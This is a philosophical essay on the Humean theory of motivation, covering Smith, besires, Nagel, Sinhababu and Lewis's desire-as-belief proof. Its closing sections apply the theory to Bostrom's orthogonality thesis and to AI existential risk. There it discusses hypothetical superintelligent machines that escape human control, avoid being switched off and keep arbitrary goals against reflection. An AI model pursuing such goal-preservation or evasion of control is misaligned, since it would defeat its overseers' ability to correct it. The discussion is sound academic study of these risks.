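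Smith's account of desire has a similar difficulty with things that people can't bring about. Gibbons's example is a fan who hopes that his team won last night. The hope ends when he hears on the radio that they lost, and it never disposed him to change the score. Smith suggests that some awkward desires would show up in betting, since a person who wants something should be willing to buy a ticket in a lottery with that thing as the prize. Sobel and Copp answer with the example of Sue, who wants the 49ers to beat their opponents in a real contest. If she won a lottery and the league simply awarded them the game, she would not have what she wanted.

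One might say instead that beliefs *ought* to fit the world, and that the world ought to fit our desires. But if a gardener wants rain and none comes, nobody thinks the weather has made a mistake. Gibbons adds that Anscombe's example doesn't support such a general claim. In one of Anscombe's cases, a man goes round Oxford with a list that includes tackle for catching sharks, and the mistake is in the list.

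These objections show that Smith's definition is wrong, but not that beliefs and desires are the same. Sobel and Copp think that the two probably differ in many of their effects, including what people infer from them. A Humean could replace Smith's definition with a longer one based on these differences.

Smith needs "a state that the world must fit" to mean the same thing throughout his argument. A man may wish that he had been born a century earlier. The world doesn't fit his wish, but he hardly has the goal of being born earlier. So if the phrase covers wishes, a person can be in such a state without having a goal. If it covers only states that get people to act, a rationalist will deny that all such states are desires, because he thinks that a moral judgement can get people to act. Smith can't assume the opposite in an argument against him.

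### Beliefs that are also desires

A rationalist might propose that some states are both beliefs and desires. The judgement that cruelty is wrong, for example, would both describe cruelty and motivate people to oppose it. Philosophers call such states "besires". Smith replied that the idea is "just plain incoherent", because if someone with a besire had a perception that its content was false, the besire would have to tend both to disappear, as a belief does, and to last, as a desire does.

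In the lecture notes *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation*, Holton (2009) answers that Smith conflates two contents. Someone who thinks that racism is wrong would give up this view on finding good evidence that racism is not wrong. But the view moves them to make the world less racist, not to make it the case that racism is wrong. So the state can coherently tend to disappear in response to one discovery and persist in response to a different one. M. O. Little had already proposed that a state might have two contents, with a different direction of fit for each.

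Law goes further and claims that a state with a single content can have both directions of fit. Suppose someone offers you a fortune to believe that pixies are marching along the wall, and you manage it. The evidence gives you a reason to drop the belief and the money gives you a reason to keep it, and these reasons don't contradict each other. This is true, but it doesn't show that the belief is also a desire, because although you want to keep the belief, it doesn't move you to make it true.

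Holton thinks that Smith is left with an appeal to simplicity, that besires would add a kind of state without explaining anything new. The Humean also has an easier time with people who change. Suppose a nurse has always thought it wrong to be short with patients, and cared about it. After years of exhausting shifts she still thinks it wrong but has stopped caring. If her thought and her caring were two states, she has lost one of them. If they were a single besire, she can't have the same moral opinion as before, although she would insist that she does. A defender of besires can say that she is wrong about this, but needs some evidence for saying so. (David Lewis's formal argument, that desires are not beliefs about what is good, concerns a different proposal.)

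### Whether "desire" is only a label

Smith accepts that hopes and wishes, for example, are not quite desires, so he uses Davidson's word "pro-attitude" to cover them all. Holton warns that this can make the theory empty. If whatever gets a person to act counts as a pro-attitude, every action comes from one, and Reid could agree. Gibbons makes the same complaint about anyone who says that an act without a desire behind it was not really intentional. Such a theory amounts to saying that "reasons that involve desires involve desires".

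To avoid this, Humeans have to say what a desire is, apart from its getting people to act, and then show that every action involves one. Intentions are a difficult case. A man might decide on Sunday to go for a run on Monday, feel no wish to go when Monday comes, and go anyway because he decided to. Holton notes that we control our intentions in a way that we don't control our desires, and that intentions seem to move us. In 1963 Davidson thought that intending would be easy to explain once we understood acting for a reason, but he later found it the harder and more basic notion.

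Holton also describes an imaginary man who switches on every radio he can find and gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. He is disposed to make sure radios are on, so by Smith's account he wants them on. Most people would hesitate to say so, because we usually expect someone who wants a thing to enjoy the prospect of getting it.

Some people with depression report that they badly want to do something but have no motivation to do it. If they are right, a desire need not dispose anyone to act. A Humean can reply that they do have some motivation, which the illness has made too weak to notice, or that they can't tell how strong their motives are. This may be true. But if a Humean can always posit desires and motives that the person can't detect, no evidence could count against Smith's argument, just as someone who can always posit a calm passion can explain any action. The Humean would do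 better to look for an independent account of desire.

### Nagel's motivated desires

Thomas Nagel challenged the theory before Smith defended it. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he accepted that a desire underlies every intentional action but denied that this supports Hume. He distinguished desires that simply come over us, such as hunger, from motivated desires, which we arrive at by thinking.

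Philippa Foot applied the idea to a woman who isn't hungry but buys food today because she will otherwise be hungry tomorrow. We can certainly say that she wants not to be hungry tomorrow, but Nagel argued that we say this only because the thought of tomorrow has moved her. The desire is "only a logically necessary condition" of her acting on that thought and need not be a cause. Her belief about tomorrow may explain both the shopping and the desire.

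In *A Niggle at Nagel*, Pigden complains that Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy all relied on this passage, whose argument he considers bad. If John is a son, he must have had parents, but his parents still helped to cause his existence. Similarly, even if the woman's shopping for that reason implies that she has a certain desire, that desire may still have caused her to go to the shop.

Pigden also doubts that it follows. He thinks a desire is a disposition to do many different things, depending on what one believes. If the woman wants not to be hungry tomorrow, she should also be inclined to accept an invitation to dinner tomorrow, and to put the food where the dog can't reach it. We can imagine someone who shops because of the belief about tomorrow and has none of these other inclinations. That would be very odd but not contradictory, so nobody can prove the Humean theory just by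 analysing the word "desire". Pigden's account also answers the worry about labels, because it implies that a desire will affect more than the one action it explains.

Pigden is right that Nagel has not shown that the woman's desire plays no role in her action. But her belief about tomorrow could have produced the desire that sent her to the shop. This would fit Smith's formula, since she wanted not to be hungry and believed that buying food would prevent it. Even if Smith's argument is sound, it shows only that she had the desire when she acted. Hume's opponents can accept this and say that reason gave her the desire.

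The case is clearer if we remove any concern for the future. Nagel imagines someone who doesn't want a thing today but believes he will want it tomorrow, and who prepares for it now. According to Gibbons, Smith replied that this person has a normative reason to prepare, not a motivating one. Gibbons finds this puzzling because, for Smith, a normative reason is a fact about what would be desirable, and the belief about tomorrow may be false. Even if false, the belief makes the preparation sensible and may well be what moved the person.

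Smith himself accepts that beliefs can produce desires, as his solution to the puzzle about moral judgement requires. In 2024 he still held that pairs of desires and beliefs explain what we do, though he allowed that people seldom think about their desires when they act. On his account, when a man stops to help a stranger, the stranger's trouble is in the foreground, as the thing he considers, and his desire to help is in the background, causing him to act. This answers critics who say that people act for considerations and not for desires, but it leaves open whether considering the stranger's trouble could have given the man that desire.

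Philip Pettit immediately objected, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith's paper did not bring out the central issue between the two sides. Nagel's examples suggest that this issue is how desires arise. Hume's claim that reason serves the passions would mean little if reason could also create them.

### Sinhababu's stronger theory

Neil Sinhababu builds an answer to that question into the theory. Sinhababu (2008), in *A Treatise of Humean Nature*, objects that on Smith's version reason could "raise an army of new desires to oppose" the ones a person already has. A theory that allows this, he thinks, has lost Hume's main idea. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, therefore defends two claims:

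- Nobody acts without a desire, and acting requires no other mental state except a belief about means.
- Reasoning can end in a new or altered desire only if it began from at least one desire.

He calls the claim about reasoning "Desire Out? Desire In!". He also leaves open whether the simplest actions involve a belief. A person who wants to move a hand right now may just move it, but Smith's formula seems to require that they believe they would move the hand by moving it.

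On this theory, the shopper who bought food for tomorrow must already have had some relevant desire, such as a general aversion to being hungry at any time. The theory restricts only how reasoning can produce desires. A drug or a blow to the head might give someone a new desire that doesn't depend on an earlier one. So might a belief, if the step from the belief to the desire is not reasoning. This makes the theory easier to reconcile with Hume, who thought that the belief in a coming pain arouses an aversion and who, on Cohon's reading, did not regard that step as reasoning. But it also means that the two sides may agree about what happened in someone's mind and disagree about whether to call it reasoning.

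Gibbons thinks that the step from "I ought to do this" to doing it can be reasonable without any desire, just as the step from two beliefs to a third can be. Sinhababu's claim is instead about which steps human minds are able to take. He allows that other creatures might work differently, so his theory has to be tested against cases. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, argues that Humeans have the burden of proof here, because their theory rules out some of our ordinary explanations of action. For example, people often say that they did something simply because they thought it was right.

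To avoid making "desire" a mere label, Sinhababu lists what desires do besides moving us:

| Effect of a desire | What happens |
|---|---|
| Motivation | People do what they believe will bring about what they want, and the pull grows with the desire and with the chance of success |
| Pleasure and displeasure | People are pleased when what they want seems likelier, or when they picture it vividly, and displeased when it seems less likely |
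| Attention | A hungry person in a kitchen notices the pie, not the grain of the table |
| Two flavours | A positive desire brings delight or disappointment, and an aversion brings relief or anxiety |
| Response to vivid images | Seeing or picturing the object strengthens the desire, above all how it feels |

### The feeling of obligation

Sinhababu uses this list to answer the old objection that acting from duty doesn't feel like acting from desire. He imagines a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers the next morning. As he sits down to mark them, friends call on their way to a party. If he stays, he may say, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do". A stronger desire to keep his promises would explain what he does but not how it feels.

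Suppose the teacher is tempted to go to the party. It seems exciting and missing it would be disappointing, but the thought of facing his students without their papers makes him anxious. Sinhababu explains these feelings by attributing to the teacher a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to failing in his obligations. If the students cancelled the deadline, the teacher would feel relief, not delight.

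A rationalist can say that the teacher's belief about his promise produces these feelings. Sinhababu replies that the rationalist needs aversions anyway. A man surrounded by bees moves away and feels anxiety, not disappointment, at the thought of staying, and no moral belief explains this. Since both sides already accept aversions, and the Humean can use them to explain the teacher's feelings, we don't need to suppose that moral beliefs have a special power to move us.

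Now suppose that the teacher never seriously considers the party. He is sorry to miss it, but marking the papers seems simply necessary, and he feels very little. Sinhababu attributes this to a lack of vivid images. "Breaking an obligation" is an abstract idea, and a reliable person rarely pictures doing it. Similarly, someone offered 100 dollars to jump from a fourth-floor window would refuse calmly, without imagining the fall. If the offer were 100 million dollars to a medical charity, he might have to think about it, and then he would picture the fall and feel terror. People can also feel that they have no choice when no obligation is involved. Someone with an expensive plane ticket for Thursday who hears of a party on Friday feels unable to go.

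This account attributes the calmness of the feeling of obligation to a lack of vivid images. It therefore predicts that the feeling will become violent when such images appear, and Sinhababu thinks it does. For example, a man's aversion to being unfaithful may be calm while he is away from his wife and grow strong when he hears her voice on the telephone.

These are good explanations of how obligation feels, but a rationalist can accept nearly all of them. He can agree that the teacher has an aversion, and that it is calm or violent for the reasons Sinhababu gives, but add that it came from the teacher's judgement that he ought to keep his promise. This view is less simple than Sinhababu's only because it includes desires that reasoning produces from beliefs alone, and the dispute is about whether such desires exist. Simplicity favours Sinhababu's theory as long as it covers every case.

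The most useful cases are therefore those in which people acquire a new moral view. A man who has always eaten meat hears an argument that it is wrong, accepts it, and soon feels uneasy at the sight of a steak. Sinhababu would say that he already had an aversion to doing wrong, or to causing suffering, and that the argument directed it at eating meat. If so, the aversion should have shown itself before, for instance in anxiety about other duties. If he had never shown any sign of it, his case would count against the claim that reasoning can motivate only by starting from an existing desire.

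## Lewis's proof that desires are not beliefs about the good

A rationalist could claim that a moral belief is itself a desire, rather than something that produces one. The American philosopher David Lewis (1941–2001) tried to refute a precise version of this view using decision theory, which treats belief and desire as matters of degree.

Lewis (1988) begins *Desire as belief* with a case an opponent might raise. A philosophy department must choose between two candidates. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good, all things considered. Your belief seems to have moved you against your desire. Lewis replies that some desires are warm, like your wish to have Neiss as a colleague, and others are cold, like your wish to hire the best candidate. Cold desires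 are much like Hume's calm passions.

The opponent can answer that your cold desire is just your belief that hiring Meane would be good. Such a desire resembles the besires that Smith called incoherent. Lewis made the claim precise enough to test. On his version, wanting A to a certain degree is believing to the same degree that A is good. In symbols, V(A) = P(A is good), where V(A) is how much someone wants A. He took his opponent to hold that this equation is true of every rational state of mind.

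### Degrees of belief and desire

P(A) is how confident someone is that A is true, from 0 for certainty that it is false to 1 for certainty that it is true. When people learn that E is true, they should rule out every possibility in which E is false and scale up the others until they add up to 1. Philosophers call this conditioning on E. The new probability of any claim X is

P(X | E) = P(X and E) / P(E).

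V(A) is the expected value of A. It is the average value of the possibilities in which A is true, weighted by how likely each would be if A were true:

V(A) = the sum, over all possibilities *w*, of P(*w* | A) × *u*(*w*),

where *u*(*w*) is how much the person values *w*.

Suppose a woman's local council is deciding whether to close her street to cars. She thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it will and a 50 per cent chance that closing the street is good, and she treats the two questions as independent. As in Lewis's simplest version, we can assume that closing the street is either good or not, with no degrees in between. Ignoring everything else she cares about, she gives a value of 1 to the street closing and this being good, and 0 to the street closing and this not being good. Then V(closing) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. This equals her degree of belief that closing is good, so she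 satisfies the equation.

### How the equation breaks

The council meets, but the woman doesn't hear the result. A friend who knows what the council decided and whether closing the street is good tells her only that if they left it open, they made a mistake. She trusts him completely, so she rules out one of the four possibilities.

| Possibility | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
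| Street closed, closing is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Street closed, closing is not good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Street open, closing is good | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Street open, closing is not good | 0.25 | 0 |

The probability that closing is good has risen from 0.5 to 0.5/0.75, or about 0.67. But V(closing) is still 0.5, because the two possibilities in which the street is closed are still equally likely. The friend's remark gives her no information about what happened if the council closed the street, so it can't affect how good she expects things to be in that case. She therefore wants the closure to degree 0.5 but believes to degree 0.67 that it is good.

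The same thing happens with almost any A:

1. Let E be a claim that A entails, so that "A and E" is just the same as A.
2. After someone learns E, the probability of any possibility given A is P(*w* | A and E), which equals P(*w* | A).
3. So V(A) doesn't change, as long as the person values each possibility as much as before.
4. Now let E be "A is true or A is good". Since "A is good" entails E, its new probability is P(A is good) / P(E).
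5. This is higher than before, unless E was already certain or there was no chance that A was good.
6. So if V(A) equalled P(A is good) before, it is now lower.

A rationalist can't answer this by requiring only that the two numbers be close, because the gap between them can be large. If the woman had started with probabilities of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the friend's remark would have raised the probability that closing is good to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and left V(closing) at 0.1. If the friend had instead said "If they left it open, they were right", the woman's original probability of 0.5 that closing is good would have fallen to 0.33, below V(closing), which would have stayed at 0.5.

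Lewis's first proof had harder algebra and used a more general rule for learning, which covers evidence that leaves people uncertain. Lewis (1996) reached the result in two steps in *Desire as belief II*. If learning that A is true leaves V(A) unchanged, the equation requires A and "A is good" to be independent in every rational state of mind. But learning "A is true or A is good" makes them dependent.

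The woman was rational before her friend spoke, and she followed the standard rule in responding to his remark. So a rationalist must give up either the equation or something in the background theory. Lewis thought the rationalist should give up the equation.

### Price on conditional belief

In the example, V(closing) equals the probability that closing is good *given that the street is closed*, both before and after the friend's remark. Huw Price proposed in *Defending desire-as-belief* (1989) that desire matches this conditional belief: V(A) = P(A is good | A). Lewis's proof doesn't apply to this equation.

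If Price's equation is right, wanting something is not simply believing it to be good. The woman can become much more confident that closing the street is good without wanting it more. Her desire corresponds to a relation between two of her degrees of belief, not to her confidence in one claim.

Lewis objected that this makes desire depend on belief in the wrong way. According to Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, Lewis thought that Price's equation amounts to V(A) = P(G | A), where G is the claim that something objectively good happens. If so, rational people who started with the same beliefs and had the same evidence would have to want the same things. Lewis didn't try to refute that view, but he had wanted a more modest opponent, who allows such people to want different things. Campbell thinks Price could reply that G may be a different claim for different people.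 We would then need to know what determines each person's G, and a Humean will say that it is what the person ultimately wants.

Campbell also argues that Lewis begs the question. He derives from the original equation that the probability of "A is good" must be a conditional probability, the probability that something good happens given A. In the table above, "closing is good" is an ordinary claim that may be true whether or not the street closes, so he thinks a defender of the equation should reject the table. But the defender then needs a claim whose probability always equals a conditional probability, and Lewis had argued in 1976 that there is no systematic way to find such claims. Campbell admits that Lewis could rely on this result, but says that the result is controversial and that relying on it would be a different argument.

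### Byrne and Hájek on causes

Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest three ways to avoid Lewis's result. The most important replaces V(A) with a measure of what A would bring about. V(A) measures how good one would expect things to be on learning that A is true, and learning of an act can raise that expectation even if the act does nothing to improve things.

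The standard example is Newcomb's problem. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take a second box containing a smaller sum. Taking only the closed box is a sign that the million is there but doesn't cause it to be there, so causal decision theorists, including Lewis, advise taking both. Lewis thought that causal decision theory tells us what to choose, while V(A) still measures what we desire. Someone who woke the next day having forgotten their choice would hope they had taken only the closed box. Byrne and Hájek find it odd to say that a person wants above all to do something, can do it, and rationally ought to do the opposite.

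Their proposal works in the example of the street. After the friend's remark, the woman has three possibilities left. If the street is closed, the value of closing it is 1 or 0, depending on whether closing it is good. If the street is open, closing it would have been good, so the value is also 1. The average of the three values is 2/3, which is her new degree of belief that closing the street is good.

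This calculation depends on a particular version of causal decision theory, in which "closing is good" means "if they closed it, things would be good". Robert Williams examines other versions in *Counterfactual desire as belief* (2010). In two common ones, a person who knows how outcomes depend on an act gives it the same value as V(A) does, so Lewis's proof applies again. He also thinks that the version that escapes the proof leads to terrible choices. In his example, you can play a game in which a fair coin is tossed a huge number of times. If it lands heads every time, you go to hell. Otherwise you get two sweets. If you refuse to play, you get one. On some leading theories of counterfactuals, it is simply true that if you played, the coin would not land heads every time. Under the version that escapes the proof, hell then has no weight and you should play.

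Byrne and Hájek's other two suggestions have greater drawbacks for the rationalist. One is that the proof applies only to highly idealised thinkers, but if anyone's desires match their beliefs about the good, theirs should. The other is that decision theory can't express the rationalist's view. This may be true, but it leaves the view without an exact statement.

### Hájek and Pettit on changing what "good" means

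Lewis assumed that "closing the street is good" is the same claim for everyone at all times. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, point out that his proof fails if the claim varies with the speaker's beliefs and desires. When the friend's remark changes the woman's state of mind, it may also change what she means by "good", and the new claim may have a probability of 0.5.

Lewis had foreseen this and thought it too easy. If we may choose a new claim for each state of mind, we can always find one with the right probability. The woman's desire for the closure is as strong as her belief that a fair coin will land heads, but nobody would say that this belief is her desire.

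Hájek and Pettit answer that some theories of ethics give independent reasons to think that the claim varies. According to one, "closing the street is good" means "I approve of closing the street". According to another, the right act for a person is the one that does the most good by that person's estimate. On that view, what is right for Jackson's doctor changes as the doctor learns more about the three drugs.

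The main problem with this view is disagreement. If I say that closing the street is good and you deny it, each of us is reporting our own attitude, and both reports can be true. Reid made much the same complaint against treating moral judgements as reports of feeling. Hájek and Pettit suggest that people may still have reason to argue if they assume that their minds work alike, since a difference in attitude would then show that at least one of them had gone wrong. The view also has trouble with degrees of desire. People usually know whether they approve of something, so their degree of belief that they approve will be close to 0 or 1, even when they want the thing only moderately.

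### Bradley and List on facts and values

The friend's remark was partly about what the council did and partly about whether closing the street is good. Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, separate the two subjects. They describe each possibility as a pair, one part giving all the facts and the other all the truths about value, and assume that the two parts are independent. Learning a pure fact then never changes the probability of a claim purely about value, and the equation still holds.

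They conclude that three claims can't all be true:

- The desire for something always equals the belief that it is desirable.
- Learning that something is true never changes how much one desires it.
- Whether something is true is sometimes evidence about whether it is desirable.

Humeans can reject the claim about desire and belief, and Bradley and List think that their opponents can reject either of the others.

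Rejecting the claim about evidence conflicts with ordinary judgements. If the woman learns that accidents on her street have doubled, she should become more confident that closing it is good. Bradley and List say that the most defensible version of their view covers only complete descriptions of the facts, such as the closure together with everything that would follow from it. That version allows her to change her mind about the closure after learning about accidents, but it no longer equates wanting the street closed with believing that closing it is good. Robert Williams would instead restrict what people can learn, because he doubts that every claim could be all that a rational person learns. But the friend's remark seems easy enough to learn, so Williams needs a reason to exclude it.

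Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, reject the claim that learning something never changes how much one desires it. They argue that this claim conflicts with the standard form of the decision theory Lewis used, in which V(A) measures how much better A is than what one already expects. Someone who is almost certain they will survive the day will not be excited to learn that they will. On this measure, the more certain something is, the closer its desirability is to neutral. Some people will dislike making desirability depend on probability, but the numbers can change without changing the ranking of possibilities from best to worse.

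### How much the proof rules out

Even if Lewis's proof fails, there is a simpler reason to reject the view that desires are beliefs about the good. How confident you are that something is good is different from how good you think it is. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that two friends, Ann and Bob, have fallen off a boat. You are nearly certain that saving Ann would be good and nearly certain that saving both would be good, but you want to save both about twice as much as you want to save only Ann. If your degree of belief that saving Ann is good is 0.9, your degree of belief that saving both is good can't be 1.8, because degrees of belief can't exceed 1.

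This suggests that desire should match the *amount* of good one expects. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that Humeans and their opponents should both accept this view, and that it is consistent with decision theory. It may face a problem like the one Lewis found, since *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis* argues that it can be combined with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. But if some version of it is right, a rational person's beliefs about how good things are could determine how much that person wants them. Lewis claimed only to be defending Hume "against one sort of opponent".

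The proof is also awkward for Humeans who deny that any desire is a belief but still think that rational people want things as much as they believe them to be good. Smith's solution to his puzzle about moral judgement relied on a similar match. If Lewis is right, the exact match fails even if "good" means only "what would satisfy my considered desires", because the numbers in the example of the street would be the same.

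The proof also doesn't show that beliefs can't cause desires. Umbrella sales depend on the chance of rain without being equal to it, and a desire may likewise depend on a belief without matching it in degree. The woman who learns about the accidents may become more confident that closing the street is good, and want it more as a result. The proof doesn't settle whether she must already have wanted a safer street.

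## Hume and the orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the Humean theory of motivation to artificial intelligence, citing Smith, Lewis and Sinhababu as its recent defenders. He argues against the assumption that a very intelligent machine would have goals like ours. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent at almost any level of intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal.

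"Orthogonal" means at right angles. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent. One point might be a machine that is far cleverer than any human being and has the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Another might aim only to make as many paperclips as it can, and would use people as raw material if that helped. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

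### What Bostrom takes from Hume

If Hume is right that beliefs cannot motivate without a desire, the paperclip machine could truly believe that killing people is wrong and go on doing it, like Hutcheson's man who accepts that a hundred stones are more than one but has no desire for heaps. This is one answer to an objection Bostrom considers, that enough intelligence might bring certain beliefs and that these beliefs would necessarily produce certain motives. Many people's first reaction to the machine is similar, that anything so clever would realise that paperclips don't matter much.

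This answer needs more than the claim that every action involves a desire. Smith accepts that claim, but he also thinks that beliefs can give rational people new desires. If moral beliefs did this in every intelligent mind, the machine would come to want to spare people and would act on that desire, as the belief-desire theory requires. Bostrom therefore needs something closer to Sinhababu's claim that reasoning cannot produce a desire unless it starts from one. Sinhababu makes this claim only about human beings. Hume also doubted that anyone could know that moral truths must move every rational mind. His doubt helps Bostrom, but it doesn't show that an indifferent mind is possible.

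### If Hume is wrong

Bostrom thinks his thesis could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves, and he gives three ways this might happen.

An agent's other desires might be strong enough to override its moral beliefs. Suppose that recognising an act as cruel always makes a machine slightly reluctant to do it, but that its desire for paperclips is a thousand times stronger. It will be cruel whenever cruelty yields more than a few extra paperclips. But it would spare people if this didn't reduce the number of paperclips, so paperclips are not quite its only goal. This defence also fails against a rationalist who thinks that a moral truth, once fully understood, always outweighs other motives.

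A highly intelligent machine might also lack the motivating beliefs. It might design factories very well and never form any view about cruelty. This is easy to imagine if the machine's work doesn't involve people, but harder if it has to understand them.

Finally, a very capable machine might have nothing that corresponds to our beliefs and desires, just as natural selection produced the eye without believing or wanting anything. Hume's theory would then not apply to the machine, whether or not it is true. But Bostrom adds the condition that someone could build such a machine to pursue any given final goal, and that condition is close to the thesis he is trying to prove.

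Bostrom presents all three as possibilities, so they show only how the thesis might survive if Hume's theory is false. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he moved the comparison with Hume to an endnote.

### Why he speaks of intelligence

Bostrom avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers, such as Parfit, use it for more than skill in reasoning. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. Even the man Parfit imagines, who doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays, could have this skill.

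This choice of word lets Bostrom concede a great deal to Hume's opponents. If Korsgaard is right that moral reasons move everyone who is fully rational, then the paperclip machine is not fully rational, but it could still predict what people will do and outwit them. He thinks instrumental skill is the most relevant concept for predicting what a system will do, since a system that isn't fully rational may still be very powerful.

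### Where Hume is an ancestor and where he is not

Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, calls Bostrom's thesis analogous to Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, but narrower. The two positions also differ in other ways:

| Question | Hume | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| What is the claim about? | How human minds work | Which minds are possible |
| What fails to determine an agent's ends? | Reason, the discovery of truth and falsehood | Intelligence, or skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning |
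| Does that capacity include acting on known means? | Hume never says so | Roughly yes, since he equates it with instrumental rationality |
| Do agents care about others? | People do by nature, through sympathy and a shared moral sense | An artificial mind need not, even slightly |

Hume seems to come closest to anticipating the thesis in his remark about preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of a finger. He thought someone could have this preference without any false belief, and the paperclip machine is a more powerful agent of the same kind. Bostrom's argument also resembles many of Hume's, which rely on the principle that whatever we can clearly conceive is possible. Bostrom supports his thesis partly by remarking that one can "easily conceive" of a machine that counts sand.

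But neither the orthogonality thesis nor Hume's theory of motivation requires the other, although the word "ancestor" suggests that the thesis depends on the theory. Bostrom's thesis might be true even if beliefs alone can motivate people. And a Humean might think that nothing could become highly intelligent without starting with drives such as curiosity and hunger, which would rule out many combinations of intelligence and goals.

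Bostrom's intelligence also differs from Hume's reason. The woman who stays on the sofa and misses her friend's wedding knows which train to catch, so she has made no mistake of reason in Hume's sense. But she is not instrumentally rational, and a machine whose goal was to make paperclips would make very few if it behaved as she did.

Hume didn't expect to meet anyone who would let the world perish to avoid a scratched finger, because he thought human nature gives us some concern for one another. Bostrom's worry about machines follows naturally from this. If concern for others comes from human nature and not from reason, we can't assume that a machine with a different nature will have it.

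### Armstrong's arguments without Hume

Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, asks which goals an intelligent machine could have, leaving aside Hume and the dispute about whether moral truths exist. He says the thesis is false if taken literally, because some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient, and others would take "five planets worth of material" to describe. He defends the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

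Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal someone gives it. No computer could run AIXI, but he imagines an agent like it designing a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue the same goal. If the design succeeded, an intelligent machine with that goal would be possible. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goal the design would fail, and that a human society with a million years, vast resources and strong motivation could neither build a machine with that goal nor achieve the goal efficiently itself. Armstrong thinks this contradicts everything we know about human nature.

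A critic could answer that a society that made paperclips only under threat would have survival, not paperclips, as its final goal. Armstrong responds by imagining a machine with two parts. One is intelligent and values its own survival above everything else. The other counts paperclips and punishes or erases the intelligent part if there are too few. The whole machine would then behave as if paperclips were its final goal.

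Armstrong also argues against the idea that all superintelligent machines would converge on a few goals, such as moral ones. Designers who wanted other goals would try to stop their machines' goals from drifting, so convergence would require nearly all of them to fail, even those who expected the problem. He repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

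His most interesting argument concerns an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. Suppose we connect an Oracle to a machine of ordinary human ability that has some arbitrary goal. The machine asks the Oracle what would happen if it took various actions, and chooses the one that best serves its goal. Together they form a superintelligent system with that goal. So if no such system is possible, no Oracle is possible either.

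This is almost exactly Hume's picture of reason and passion, with the Oracle finding truths and the other machine supplying the desire. The argument therefore doesn't entirely avoid Hume's dispute with the rationalists. Reid could say that an Oracle with enough knowledge of human beings would know moral truths and care about them, and might refuse to help. Armstrong has to assume that something can discover truths and report them to anyone, whatever they plan to do. That seems plausible, but it is close to what Hume was trying to prove.

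### Whether the definition begs the question

One objection to Bostrom is that he makes the orthogonality thesis true by definition. If "intelligence" means whatever produces beliefs but not desires, then intelligence cannot determine what an agent desires. Millgram made a similar complaint about Hume's definition of reason.

Bostrom, however, defines intelligence as a set of skills, which leaves open whether those skills can go with every goal. Similarly, we might define strength as the ability to lift heavy weights, without mentioning body size, but it wouldn't follow that people of any size can be strong. So the thesis isn't trivially true, but Bostrom can't establish it by pointing to the definition.

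The critic has a better case against Bostrom's appeal to strong standing desires. Suppose a man craves a drug and a treatment makes him much more intelligent. We can't assume that the craving will survive the treatment. Bostrom could reply that he needs only the possibility of a highly intelligent agent with that craving. Armstrong likewise says he isn't trying to show that goals and intelligence can vary freely over time. But the process that makes a real machine intelligent may also affect its goals.

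### Müller and Cannon on two kinds of intelligence

Bostrom's thesis often serves as a premise in an argument that AI could cause human extinction. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set the argument out like this:

1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

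Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that "intelligence" means something different in each. In the second premise it means skill at reaching a given goal, while in the first it has to mean general intelligence, like ours but greater, because a program that only finds good moves in a board game threatens nobody. To escape human control, the program would have to think about the world outside the game and notice, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off.

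Müller and Cannon imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. According to the argument for existential risk, it might think of robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, but it could never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They think this line between the thoughts it can and can't have is arbitrary. They argue that a mind able to think of the robbery should also be able to ask whether winning matters.

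Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all of these thoughts, but it needs a standard for deciding whether to replace its goal, and the only one it has is the goal itself. If the paperclip machine asks whether it should preserve ecosystems instead, it will work out which aim would lead to more paperclips, and usually keep the one it has. It might switch if a stronger machine threatened to destroy paperclips unless it did, but it would do so for the sake of paperclips.

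Häggström's reply resembles Hutcheson's regress of ends and has the same gap. A rationalist can agree that reasoning about goals must stop somewhere, but say that it may stop when the machine sees that something is good.

Häggström adds that if the machine gave up paperclips after reflection, its final goal must have been something else, such as making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. This is like inventing a calm passion to explain every action, and Häggström admits that his reasoning is somewhat circular.

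But to undermine the orthogonality thesis, Müller and Cannon have to show that every general intelligence would give up bad goals, not just that one could reconsider its goals, as people sometimes do. They doubt that a mind could have moral insight without moral motivation, and they note that Kant and Hume disagreed about this. Their objection is therefore inconclusive without an answer to Hume.

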